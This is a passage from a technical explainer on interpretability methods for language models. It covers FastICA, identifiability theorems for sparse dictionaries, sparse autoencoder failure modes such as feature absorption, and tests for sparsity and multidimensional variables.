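Negentropy is hard to compute, so algorithms use simpler substitutes. Kurtosis is one, but a few extreme tokens can dominate it. Hyvärinen, in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*, shows that almost any error function can serve, including some that are robust to outliers. A common choice is log cosh, which grows only linearly for large values. FastICA then works as follows:

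1. Subtract the mean and whiten the activations.
2. Start with a random set of perpendicular directions of length one.
3. Replace each direction w by E[x g(w·x)] − E[g′(w·x)]w, where g is the derivative of the chosen function (tanh for log cosh).
4. Make the directions perpendicular and of length one again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the directions stop moving.

With kurtosis, g(u) = u³. When the weights are measured along the true variables, step 3 turns each weight wᵢ into κ(zᵢ)wᵢ³. For the two ±1 variables, each update therefore cubes the tangent of the angle to the nearest axis, which leaves a direction at exactly 45° unchanged. A direction that starts 30° from an axis moves to 10.9°, then to 0.4°, and then to within a ten-thousandth of a degree.

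To check convergence, the program computes 1 − |w_new·w_old| for each direction. The standard rule accepts a fit only when this number is below a threshold for every direction. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, no direction turned by more than about 0.8° in the last step. But a converged fit can still have dependent outputs. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that if the ICA model is wrong, the procedure only returns projection-pursuit directions. It can therefore also find false structure when there are few tokens.

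### ICA on language models

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied FastICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer of each model, they collected one million residual-stream activations at random positions in documents from the Pile, a large text collection. They also analysed the token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens at the network's input.

Ordinary FastICA usually failed to converge. On GPT-2 Small, only 2 of 12 layers passed the strict check. Dividing each activation vector by its length raised this to 8. Liu and Han then added a looser rule, which accepts a layer when 95% of its components have converged and flags the remaining components as unstable. This brought the total to 10. Where a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. Dividing by length discards any information in the length, but it also removes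 a source of misleading heavy tails, since differences in length make every projection less Gaussian.

They next compared the excess kurtosis of the ICA directions, public SAE atoms and 32,768 random directions per layer. In all three models, random projections were close to Gaussian, SAE atoms scored clearly higher and ICA directions scored highest. The ICA result mainly confirms that the search worked, because FastICA maximises non-Gaussianity. The SAE result is more informative, since SAE training does not reward kurtosis.

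But the comparison probably understates how well the SAEs do. ICA has two directions for each variable. Projecting the data onto the reading direction gives the variable's value, and the writing direction is the atom itself. The two differ unless the atoms are perpendicular. Liu and Han used the reading directions for ICA but the writing directions for the SAEs, so the SAE projections include interference from overlapping atoms.

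### High kurtosis and short context

A high-kurtosis direction might respond to a single word or to a broad topic. To distinguish these cases, Liu and Han took each component's strongest examples, typically about 20, and cut the preceding text down to the last few tokens. They recorded the length of the shortest ending, up to 11 tokens, for which the component kept its sign and still ranked among the 15 strongest. The average of these lengths is the component's effective receptive field.

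Components with higher excess kurtosis tended to depend on less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Most components in early layers depended on only a token or two, while later layers had more components that depended on longer passages. The components that depended on the most context were often most common in the middle layers. The table shows examples of the pattern and some exceptions.

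| Label | Model | Context needed (tokens) | Excess kurtosis | Confidence in label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "After" | GPT-2 Small | 1.0 | 298 | high |
| Gaming language | GPT-2 Small | 3.2 | 31 | high |
| Repetition of a prior section header | GPT-2 Small | 7.7 | 23 | medium |
| Polynomial or quadratic expression | Gemma 2 2B | 4.2 | 2.6 | high |
| Memorised string in a code snippet | Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 11+ | 184 | low |

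An analyst who keeps only the directions with the highest kurtosis will therefore collect mostly word detectors. The link may also explain why high-kurtosis directions are easier to label. If a single word activates a component, that word appears in every top example. A component that depends on a distant heading is harder to recognise.

### The human audit and its missing control

Liu and Han sampled 50 converged components from each model and had experts label whichever side of each component had the strongest example. ICA can't determine signs, so a component's positive and negative sides may need different labels. This can happen when two variables share an axis in opposite directions, as in f = z₁ − z₂.

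The annotators examined the top examples and, in ambiguous cases, weaker ones. They then wrote prompts that should activate the component and matched prompts that should not. For the "After" component, "The puppy ran after the ball" gave a score of −22.7, while replacing "after" with "through" gave 1.5.

Of the 150 components, 127 received high-confidence labels, 8 medium, 7 low and 8 remained unclear. The annotators classed 54 as responding mainly to particular words and 33 to short phrases. A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. Many labels became narrower in the process. For example, "Scientific research, Citation" was narrowed to the full stop that ends a title in a scientific reference.

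The full list also suggests that ICA's least non-Gaussian components are less useful. Six of the eight unclear components had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, compared with one of the 127 high-confidence components. FastICA always returns the number of components requested, so some may just fill the dimensions left over after it finds the strongly non-Gaussian ones.

The audit had no random control. Liu and Han measured the kurtosis of random directions but do not report having anyone label them, so we don't know how many of 150 random directions would also have received high-confidence labels. The number might not be small, because early studies of image classifiers and BERT found that random directions can look meaningful when judged by their top examples. The prompt tests are stricter than reading top examples, but the second expert saw the original labels and checked only components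 that already had a high-confidence label. A blind comparison with randomly rotated axes of the same whitened activations would be fairer.

### Usefulness on SAEBench

Liu and Han also ran two tests from SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs. One of them, sparse probing, trains a linear classifier to predict a property of a text from only the k components that best separate the training examples. Across eight datasets, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than both PCA and ITDA, a method that builds a dictionary with less compute than training an SAE.

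In targeted probe perturbation, the experimenter sets the N components most associated with a class to zero and measures whether the performance of that class's classifier drops more than that of the others. ICA did better than the SAEs when N was small or moderate. With larger N, the SAEs caught up and sometimes did better, perhaps because they have many more atoms. Liu and Han caution that this test can be sensitive to its settings. Both tests measure effects on classifiers that the experimenters trained, so neither establishes that the model's later layers use these components. Neither comparison included randomly rotated axes.

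ICA and SAEs find related structure, though usually not the same variables. In a sample of components from the audit, the median cosine similarity between a component and its closest SAE atom was 0.42 to 0.44, depending on the model, and the best matches reached 0.68 to 0.75. By comparison, a random direction in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with the closest of 30,000 random atoms.

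### Resolving the remaining linear ambiguity

If independently trained networks agree up to a linear map, ICA should in principle align their axes too. Nelson and colleagues prove a version of this claim. If two representations match up to a linear map with error at most ε, then after whitening and ICA they match up to the order and sign of their coordinates, with error at most Kε + K′ε². The constants grow when whitening amplifies directions of very small variance, and when ICA's best rotation is only slightly better than nearby rotations, as it is for nearly Gaussian variables.

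The theorem assumes that ICA converges to a well-defined solution, but it doesn't require the variables to be independent. It therefore provides only statistical identifiability. Another theorem gives structural identifiability, but it requires independent non-Gaussian sources, a process that nearly preserves distances when it turns those sources into data, and a network that reconstructs its input perfectly.

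In practice, ICA removes only part of the mismatch between networks. For the two copies of Pythia-160M, it closed a quarter of the gap between the best reordering of axes and the best rigid motion. It closed more of the gap for two pairs of masked autoencoders (59% and 38%), which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input, and for a pair of ResNet-18 image classifiers (40%).

Nelson and colleagues also tested whether ICA finds known factors in ordinary autoencoders trained on four image datasets. They measured modularity, the degree to which each learned value encodes only one true factor. ICA raised the average modularity score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best of three specialised methods.

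Their experiment on cell images has the random control that *ICA Lens* lacks. They whitened the activations of a large masked autoencoder, then applied either the ICA rotation or a random one. They trained decision trees on the results to detect whether cells had undergone a particular genetic edit, and tested them on batches of images held out from training. These trees split the data on one coordinate at a time, so the choice of axes matters even though both versions hold the same information. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ICA scored modestly higher than the random rotation for all six genes, by 0.023 to 0.043. It beat whitening without a further rotation by less, 0.004 to 0.025.

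### When variables are not independent

Concepts in text are often correlated, as Python code and indentation are. ICA can't return both as separate variables, because its outputs are uncorrelated by construction. The resulting error grows with the correlation. In whitened space, the cosine of the angle between two variables equals their correlation, so variables correlated at 0.5 lie 60° apart, while ICA's directions lie 90° apart. At best, ICA can place each direction 15° from its target, for a correlation of 0.97 with the true variable. If the variables are correlated at 0.9, the best it can do for both is 0.85. ICA may instead recover one variable well and return only the part of the other that is uncorrelated with it.

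Outputs can also be strongly non-Gaussian without being independent. Suppose x = rg, where g is a vector of independent standard Gaussians and r is a random scale factor that they all share. The projection of x onto any direction then has the same heavy-tailed distribution. FastICA still returns axes, but they reflect chance variation in the sample, and a new sample gives different ones.

*Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) studies a weaker assumption, pairwise mean independence, in which knowing one variable doesn't change the expected value of another. Variables with a shared volume satisfy it. The paper shows that non-Gaussianity is then no longer enough to identify the axes uniquely, and that further conditions on the higher-order statistics are needed. Nelson and colleagues observe that if the data did not come from a linear mixture of independent variables, there may be no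 independent axes to find, in which case Comon's theorem does not apply.

### Measuring leftover dependence

FastICA returns directions whether or not independent ones exist, so the analyst has to test the outputs for independence, preferably on documents not used in the fit. Correlations between the outputs are uninformative because whitening has already removed them. Correlations between their squares or absolute values can reveal whether two outputs tend to be large on the same tokens or on different ones. For sparse variables, the simplest check is to count how often two are active together. If each is active on 1% of tokens and they are independent, both should be active on about 100 tokens in a million, so a count of 2,000 would be clear evidence of dependence.

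Shuffling provides the baseline by pairing one component's values with another component's values from a different document, which breaks any link between them but keeps each component's distribution. The threshold has to allow for the number of comparisons, because 768 components form 294,528 pairs. Tests on pairs can miss dependence among larger groups. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and z₃ = z₁z₂, then every pair is independent, although any two variables determine the third.

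Mutual information measures every kind of dependence, but estimating it for hundreds of outputs at once is impractical. In the formula I(y) = C − ΣJ(yᵢ), J(yᵢ) is the negentropy of output yᵢ and C is the same for every rotation. The difference in total negentropy between ICA and a random rotation therefore equals the dependence that ICA removed, though the amount that remains is unknown. *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis* (Cardoso, 2003) extends the analysis to outputs that may be correlated, splitting mutual information into a term for correlation and a term for non-Gaussianity. An analyst can use this split to tell whether a change of axes reduced dependence by removing correlations or by finding less Gaussian directions.

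The evaluations in *ICA Lens* do not measure whether the components are independent of one another, and some examples suggest they are not. At one occurrence of the word "bank" in GPT-2 Small, components labelled "Financial" and "Dollar, Euro" were both among the five strongest in the same layer. Topics this closely related probably occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Dependence that remains after ICA may also mean that several components belong to one multidimensional variable, or that the network mixes its variables nonlinearly.

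### More variables than dimensions

Standard ICA returns at most d components, so in superposition it must leave some variables out or mix them. For example, suppose three independent variables have equal variance and the same excess kurtosis κ, and their atoms have equal length and lie at 120° to one another in a plane. The projection at any angle then has an excess kurtosis of exactly κ/2, so a search based on kurtosis cannot distinguish the atoms from other directions. Other statistics still can. If the variables are skewed, as rare on-off variables are, the skewness of the projection varies with the angle and peaks at each of the three atoms.

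Overcomplete ICA uses such statistics to look for more than d atoms. In theory, the dictionary remains identifiable up to order, sign and scale if every variable is non-Gaussian and no two atoms lie along the same line. The main obstacle is computation. One approach decomposes the table of all fourth-order statistics, which has about 15 billion distinct entries for GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. Liu and Han leave overcomplete ICA to future work.

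Even a perfect overcomplete dictionary would not determine the values on a given token. Independence makes some combinations of values more probable than others, but choosing one requires an assumption about how the values are distributed, such as that most are zero.

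## Testing for sparsity

Sparsity is such an assumption, and it can also determine the dictionary itself, even when there are more variables than dimensions. If only a few variables are nonzero at each token, the activations lie in low-dimensional subspaces, each spanned by a few atoms, and we can infer the atoms' directions from those subspaces.

When only one variable is active at a time, every activation lies on a line through the origin in the direction of one atom. Rotating the dictionary would move its atoms off these lines. When two variables are active at a time, the activations lie on planes that each contain two atoms. An atom is then the line where several planes meet, so an analyst can find it only if its variable appears with at least two different partners. The theorems on sparse dictionaries therefore require variables to appear in varied combinations, with few active at a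 time.

As before, a dictionary has k atoms in d dimensions. The largest number of variables active (nonzero) at any token is s. A list of values is s-sparse if at most s of its entries are nonzero.

### Spark

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that one is a weighted sum of the others. Three atoms at 120° to each other in a plane have spark 3, because any two point along different lines but all three sum to zero.

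If the spark is greater than 2s, no activation has two different s-sparse descriptions. Suppose Az = Az′, where z and z′ are both s-sparse. Then A(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2s nonzero entries. Any 2s atoms are linearly independent, so z = z′. In the 120° example, this guarantee holds for one active variable but not two, since a₁ + a₂ and −a₃ are the same activation.

Allowing only non-negative values, as most SAEs do, removes that clash. Every point in the plane then lies between exactly one pair of neighbouring atoms, so its values are unique for a given dictionary. But if the activations fill the plane, the dictionary itself is not unique, because rotating the three atoms by any angle gives another dictionary that describes the activations just as well with two atoms active at a time.

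In d dimensions, the spark is at most d + 1. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every dictionary has a spark above 2s when d is at least 2s. In 4,096 dimensions, that allows up to 2,048 active variables. But checking whether a particular dictionary meets this condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large dictionaries.

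### When the dictionary is unique

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that the same condition, a spark above 2s, makes the dictionary unique if the data are varied enough. Suppose A meets this condition and has k atoms, and the data include enough activations from every possible set of s variables. Then any dictionary of k atoms that describes all the data exactly with s-sparse values equals A, up to the order, sign and scale of the atoms.

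The proof is short for s = 1. Each true atom aᵢ must be a multiple of some atom in the rival dictionary. If two true atoms were multiples of the same rival atom, they would be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. So the true atoms pair off one to one with the rival atoms.

For larger s, the rival has C(k, s) possible active sets, the number of ways to choose s atoms from k. If s·C(k, s) tokens share the same s active variables, at least s of those tokens must also share an active set in the rival. When the values vary enough, the activations of those s tokens span the same space as the s true atoms, so the s rival atoms must span it too. Repeating this for every combination of s variables matches each space spanned by true atoms to one spanned by rival atoms, and the overlaps between spaces then match the individual atoms.

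With randomly drawn values, s + 1 tokens are enough for each combination of s active atoms. For 100 atoms with 3 active at a time, the 161,700 combinations require 646,800 tokens. For 16,384 atoms with 64 active, there are about 10¹⁸⁰ combinations, far more than any collection of text could cover. So the theorem explains how sparsity can determine a dictionary, but we can't use it to certify one for a language model.

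Garfinkle and Hillar show that far fewer combinations are enough. One sufficient condition is that every variable appears in the same number of combinations and is the only variable common to all the combinations that contain it. A well-chosen set of k combinations always suffices, and sometimes far fewer will do, although each combination still needs a very large number of tokens. The result also tolerates noise, with errors in the atoms growing in proportion to the reconstruction error, and it covers dictionaries that are slightly too large. For example, if 100 variables are arranged in a 10 × 10 grid, the rows and columns give 20 combinations that meet the condition. A dictionary of 105 atoms that fits such data must contain at least 95 of the true atoms.

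### Restricted isometry

Two nearly parallel atoms are linearly independent, but a little noise makes them hard to tell apart. The restricted isometry property excludes such cases. It holds with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Av‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every v with at most 2s nonzero entries. Identification depends on the lower bound, often written ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖. If two s-sparse lists of values produce activations within ε of each other, the lists themselves differ by at most ε/γ. For two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.98, γ is 0.14, so a small error in the activation can become an error seven times larger in the values.

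Checking the property directly means examining every set of 2s atoms. A guarantee based on μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms, takes less computation. A description with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active atoms is sparser than any alternative. With 32,768 atoms in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, μ is at least 0.02, so the guarantee covers at most 25 active atoms. *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) explains that such worst-case bounds can't be improved in general, but that the limit is much higher for typical combinations. A random set of atoms is unlikely to have an equally sparse alternative, even when the number of active atoms is nearly proportional to d, though variables in text do not combine at random.

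In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) propose a practical compromise: checking restricted isometry only on unions of pairs of active sets that an SAE actually uses. They prove that this weaker property makes an SAE nearly identifiable if its active sets are also varied enough. The check is worthwhile because, as they show, two SAEs can have the same dictionary and reconstruction error yet assign different values to the same activations.

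### Smaller rivals need more active atoms

Hillar and Sommer compare dictionaries of the same size, but an analyst doesn't know how many variables a network has. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, let both the size and the number of active atoms vary. They assume that f = Az holds exactly, that A satisfies the lower restricted isometry bound, and that the values are non-negative and s-sparse. Every combination of s variables must also occur, with varied values. Any rival dictionary that satisfies the same kind of bound and describes every activation exactly then faces three limits:

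- It cannot keep the number of active atoms below s on every input, however many atoms it has.
- If it has k atoms and never uses more than s at once, it is the true dictionary.
- If it has fewer than k atoms, it must use at least 2s of them on some input.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the last limit with a small vocabulary. Someone who usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would then need two words, such as "nosidewalk sidewalktree", instead of one.

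The proof links each true atom to the rival atoms that rebuild it. If the rival always used fewer than 2s atoms, each true atom could be paired with a different rival atom linked to it. The rival would then have at least k atoms, so it would not be smaller.

The theorem limits the maximum number of active atoms, but many SAE losses penalise the average. It therefore doesn't rule out a larger dictionary with added atoms for common combinations, which could lower the average while keeping the same maximum. The theorem also requires every combination to occur, which fails for hierarchies because a token can't be about labradors without being about dogs. Peng and colleagues remark that the theorem's conclusion is so strong that it might count as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

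### The recovery principle for undersized dictionaries

An SAE may well have fewer atoms than the network has variables. Peng and colleagues prove that it can still find the common ones. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which variable i is active, and let T(k′) be the sum of these shares for all variables that rank below the k′ most common. Suppose that a dictionary of k′ atoms, with the correct s, has an average squared error within a fixed factor of the best possible. It then recovers every variable for which

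pᵢ ≥ C·T(k′).

Recovery means some learned atom points in nearly the right direction and some learned value is active on nearly the right inputs. The constant C depends on how close the match must be, but not on k or k′. The theorem also requires that in every pair of variables, each sometimes appears without the other, that exactly s variables are active on each input, and that their values are spread fairly evenly.

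If the frequency of the i-th most common variable falls as 1/i², the number of variables guaranteed to be recoverable grows as the square root of the SAE's size, k′, so an SAE four times as large doubles that number. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered many more variables than the proof guarantees. The proof again uses the geometry of slices. A dictionary that reconstructs the space spanned by s common atoms must contain s atoms that span nearly the same space, and overlaps between such spaces isolate individual atoms.

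An atom in a small SAE may be correct even though the dictionary is incomplete. It should also reappear in larger SAEs, and most atoms did in experiments on two text-embedding models.

### When training produces sparse mixtures

These theorems assume that the activations are linear mixtures of sparse variables. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) investigate when supervised training leads to such mixtures. In their model, hidden variables z determine the input, and the probability of each label depends on a linear function W\*z. The rank r of W\* is the number of independent combinations of the variables that affect the labels.

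If the network's last layer has at least r units, every optimal representation has the form Az, plus a part that doesn't affect the output. With fewer units, the optimal representation is generally nonlinear, so a linear dictionary would be the wrong model.

Zhou and Klindt add two conditions for recovering individual variables. The variables must be s-sparse, and the matrix of combinations that affect the labels must have a spark above 2s. The learned A then maps two lists of values to the same activation exactly when that matrix maps them to the same output, so A's spark is also above 2s. Anyone who knew A could therefore work out the values from an activation. Finding A from the activations alone is a separate problem and requires varied combinations of variables.

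In this model, variables can outnumber dimensions because the labels depend on only a few combinations of the variables. Superposition is usually explained differently, as the result of a network having too few dimensions for the variables it needs. That resembles the case with fewer than r units, for which the theory predicts a nonlinear representation. The results also describe perfectly trained classifiers and the part of the last layer that affects the output, so they offer limited support for dictionaries fitted to the middle layers of a language model.

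### What the best SAE looks like

An SAE is trained to minimise a loss, and it computes its values with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear function rather than by searching for the sparsest exact description. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, show that these values can be wrong even when the atoms are right. For example, if three atoms at 120° to each other have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, an SAE that projects the activation on each atom and replaces negative results with zero returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Cui and colleagues prove that the optimal SAE is unique and returns the correct values only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every activation contains at most one variable.

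The learned atoms can also be wrong. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) find solutions with essentially zero reconstruction error that contain none of the true atoms. Training can also stall at a poor solution. In their two-variable example, one learned atom points midway between two perpendicular true atoms and responds to both variables, while the other learned atom never activates. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder brings no immediate improvement. Such dead atoms are common in practice. Shi and colleagues report that they can make up 90% of a wide TopK SAE trained without countermeasures, compared with 7% of a 16-million-atom SAE trained with countermeasures.

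*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) drops the assumption that sparse variables generated the data. Its analysis applies to any activations, but assumes an ideal encoder and a penalty on the total size of the values. For two atoms i and j, let uⱼ = zⱼ/mean(zⱼ) − 1, where zⱼ is atom j's value, so uⱼ equals −1 whenever atom j is off. At an optimum, the negative of the cosine similarity between the atoms must lie within the range of uⱼ when atom i is off.

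Independent sparse variables easily satisfy the condition, because each is sometimes off and sometimes strongly active while the other is off. Hierarchical variables don't. If i is "dog" and j is "labrador", then uⱼ is always −1 when "dog" is off, so the condition holds only if the cosine similarity is 1, which would make the two atoms identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains an atom that is active only when another one is, whether or not the network represents the hierarchy.

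A trained SAE behaved as the theory predicts. Dorrell tested an SAE for GPT-2 Small on text like its training data and found no violations among about 14 million ordered pairs of atoms. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French, German or computer code. A dictionary's lack of parent–child pairs is weak evidence about the network, because the training objective would remove them anyway.

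Dorrell's theory also explains why a single variable that is active on more than half of tokens becomes a pair of atoms pointing in opposite directions. An analyst who finds such a pair should consider whether it is one variable. The theory also explains why, with unlimited atoms, an optimal dictionary can give every data point its own atom. One atom aligned with an activation incurs a smaller penalty than two that add up to it. Peng and colleagues' theory does not predict this endless splitting, because it limits the number of active atoms but does not penalize each one.

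### Running the test

The test begins with several dictionaries, each fitted with a different number of active atoms, such as 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400. A TopK SAE uses the same number on every token, even though some tokens carry more information than others. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, so it can use more atoms where they are needed. The sparsity–reconstruction curve plots reconstruction error on new documents against the number of active atoms.

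The curve means little without a baseline, because any large dictionary improves as more atoms become active. One baseline is a rotated copy of the data. With mean μ, covariance Σ and a random rotation Q,

f′ = μ + Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) (f − μ)

has the same mean and covariance as f, but its sparse structure no longer lines up with the dictionary. The analyst keeps the dictionary fixed and describes both f and f′ with the same number of atoms. A search procedure such as orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one atom at a time, is fairer here than the SAE's own encoder, which training has adapted to f. If the dictionary captures real sparse structure, it should rebuild f much more accurately than f′.

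Refitting the dictionary to the rotated copy would remove the difference the test is meant to measure. If a dictionary A describes the activations f sparsely, then Σ^(1/2)QΣ^(−1/2)A describes the rotated copy f′ with exactly the same coefficients. For example, suppose each activation lies on one of two perpendicular axes. After a 45° turn, the old dictionary needs two atoms per token, but a refitted one needs only one. For refitted dictionaries, a better baseline is Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance, which has no sparse structure to find.

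### Choosing the number of active atoms

A good score against these baselines shows that the activations are sparse in some dictionary, but not that the atoms are right. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that an SAE can learn the wrong atoms if it uses the wrong number of them at a time. Their synthetic data had 50 variables along perpendicular atoms in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active. An SAE with 11 active atoms recovered the variables. With only 5, every atom it learned was a mixture, yet its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the true dictionary under the same limit. The correct dictionary would therefore have scored worse than the wrong one on a sparsity–reconstruction curve.

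Correlations between variables cause this mixing. Suppose an SAE lacks the capacity to code z₂, which is on for 30% of tokens where z₁ is on and 10% where z₁ is off. The constant term in the reconstruction can supply 0.1 of a₂ everywhere, and adding another 0.2 of a₂ to the atom for z₁ reduces the average error. If z₂ is less common when z₁ is on, the atom gains a negative amount of a₂ instead. In a smaller experiment with five variables, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and reduced the average number of active atoms from 2 to 1.8. Training moved the SAE away from that solution, and its atoms mixed variables in line with their correlations.

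Too many active atoms also caused mixing, but many atoms remained correct. An SAE that started with 20 active atoms and decreased to 11 found the true variables, whereas one that started with 2 and increased to 11 kept many of its errors. It is therefore safer to start with too many active atoms and reduce the number than to start with too few.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate how many atoms should be active per input by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms. When atoms mix features, they share components, which raises the average. In their synthetic data, the average was lowest at the true number. In sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 atoms for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 atoms were active. Performance on sparse probing also peaked near 200, while many public SAEs use fewer than 100.

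The figure of 200 is only a rough guide. Some curves had wide, flat minima, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the statistic better at ruling out numbers that are clearly too low than at finding an exact optimum. They also suspect that the same number can be too low for some variables and too high for others. An earlier study of first-letter detection in Gemma 2 2B found the cleanest atoms in public SAEs with 25 to 100 active atoms, depending on the layer.

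### Feature absorption

Even with the right number of atoms, optimizing for sparsity can produce the wrong ones when variables form a hierarchy. Suppose a parent variable is on for 10% of tokens and its child is on for 2%, but only when the parent is also on. The true dictionary has one atom for each variable. An alternative dictionary adds the parent's direction to the child's atom and switches the parent's atom off whenever the child is on, so those tokens need one active atom instead of two.

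| Tokens | Share | Active atoms, true dictionary | Active atoms, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither variable on | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 8% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Average per token | | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Both versions reconstruct perfectly, so the merged version scores better because it is sparser. It also scores better under a penalty on the total size of the values. If the true atoms are perpendicular and both variables equal 1, merging lowers the penalty from 0.12 to 0.108. This reduction is smaller because the merged atom must have length one, which raises its value to 1.41.

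*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this effect feature absorption and found it in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE atom in layer 3 seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a separate atom for "short" was active instead. The "short" atom had only about a fifth of the first atom's alignment with the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Deleting its contribution strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. Deleting only the part outside the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect. The model was therefore still using the first-letter variable on "short", even though the "starts with S" atom was inactive.

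To measure absorption more widely, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens on which a linear probe detected the first letter but the main SAE atoms for that letter were all inactive. They counted a case as absorption only if one other atom aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low because it excludes cases where several atoms share the parent's direction or the main atom is only weakly active.

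Absorption may not be inevitable under every objective. Peng and colleagues prove a version of the recovery principle for families of one parent and two children. If a family is common enough, the dictionary has a value that is active on nearly the right inputs for each member. Two features of their setting make this possible. They limit the number of active atoms without charging for each one, and they allow the child's value to exceed the parent's. Absorption amounts to rewriting the activation as

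z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p − z_c)a_p + z_c(a_c + a_p),

where p is the parent and c the child. If the two values are always equal, the first term on the right disappears and the SAE saves an atom. If the child's value is sometimes larger, the parent's new value would have to be negative, which most SAEs can't represent.

The evidence on larger dictionaries is mixed. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE was not enough to solve the problem. In one hierarchy that Peng and colleagues studied, recovery of the parent fell as the SAE grew and then rose again, and the dip disappeared when smaller SAEs were allowed more active atoms. Until this is settled, an inactive atom is weak evidence that its variable is off. Comparing the atom with a linear probe for the same property can reveal cases where the variable is on but the atom is inactive.

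### Variables that always occur together

Sparsity does little to help identify two variables that are always active together. If their values vary separately, the activations lie in a plane, and many different pairs of atoms can describe them with two atoms active at a time. A penalty on the total size of the values may still select the right pair if the values are non-negative and each is sometimes tiny compared with the other, because the true atoms then lie along the edges of the data. If the two values keep a fixed ratio, a single atom can replace both. Peng and colleagues point out that no method can separate variables that coincide exactly on its data.

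Counting how often each of two atoms is active without the other helps show whether the sample can separate them. If either count is close to zero, the sample should include a broader range of text. In a sample of Python code, for example, "code" might never be active without "Python", but adding other programming languages would separate them.

### Dependence over time

The standard SAE loss is a sum over tokens, with no term that links one token to another. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) interprets the sparsity penalty as a prior, an assumption about the values made before seeing the data. Under this interpretation, using this loss amounts to assuming that the values at different tokens are independent and that the number of active variables follows the same distribution throughout a text.

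Activations from two language models fit neither assumption. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations locally rose steadily with position in the text, whereas the number for artificial data with a stable correlation structure stayed nearly constant. Up to 80% of an activation's variance lay in the space spanned by the activations at the previous 500 tokens. If the variance were spread evenly across all 4,096 dimensions, 500 random directions would capture only 12% of it.

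The data can outweigh a prior, so the fitted values can still be correlated over time. A fixed limit on active atoms is a more serious problem, because it may be higher than needed near the start of a text and too low later on. Recording the number of active atoms and the reconstruction error separately for early and late positions would reveal this. Lubana and colleagues propose a different decomposition, which predicts part of each activation from the preceding context and requires only the remainder to be sparse.

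They also prove that, when activations lie on a smooth surface, an accurate reconstruction with no more active atoms than the surface's local dimension must use different sets of atoms for some neighbouring points. Too strict a limit therefore makes the SAE divide one continuous structure into patches, each of which can look like a separate variable.

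## Deciding how many dimensions a variable occupies

Some variables need a plane or a larger subspace, and an SAE tends to divide them into patches because each of its atoms has only one direction.

A variable's dimension can mean two things. Its linear dimension is the number of directions in the smallest subspace that contains all its values. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a value on the shape those values form. A circle has a linear dimension of two, but a single angle locates any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is one.

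### The days of the week on a circle

Suppose a network places the seven days at equal angles on a circle of radius one. Moving forward one day is then always a rotation of about 51°, including from Sunday to Monday. One coordinate is not enough to represent this rotation. On the axis through Monday, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday have −0.22, and Thursday and Friday have −0.90.

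No axis in the plane stands out either. If the days are equally common, the projection at any angle has mean 0, variance 1/2 and fourth moment 3/8, so its excess kurtosis is

(3/8)/(1/2)² − 3 = −1.5.

That figure applies only to the tokens where the variable is active. If the variable is active on a fraction p of all tokens and zero elsewhere, the excess kurtosis is 1.5/p − 3, or 147 when p = 0.01. Any direction in the plane will therefore look like a strong, sparse variable, and kurtosis gives no basis for choosing among them.

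### Testing whether a plane holds one variable or two

Any two variables span a plane, so finding a plane is not enough. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multidimensional variable reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet either of two conditions:

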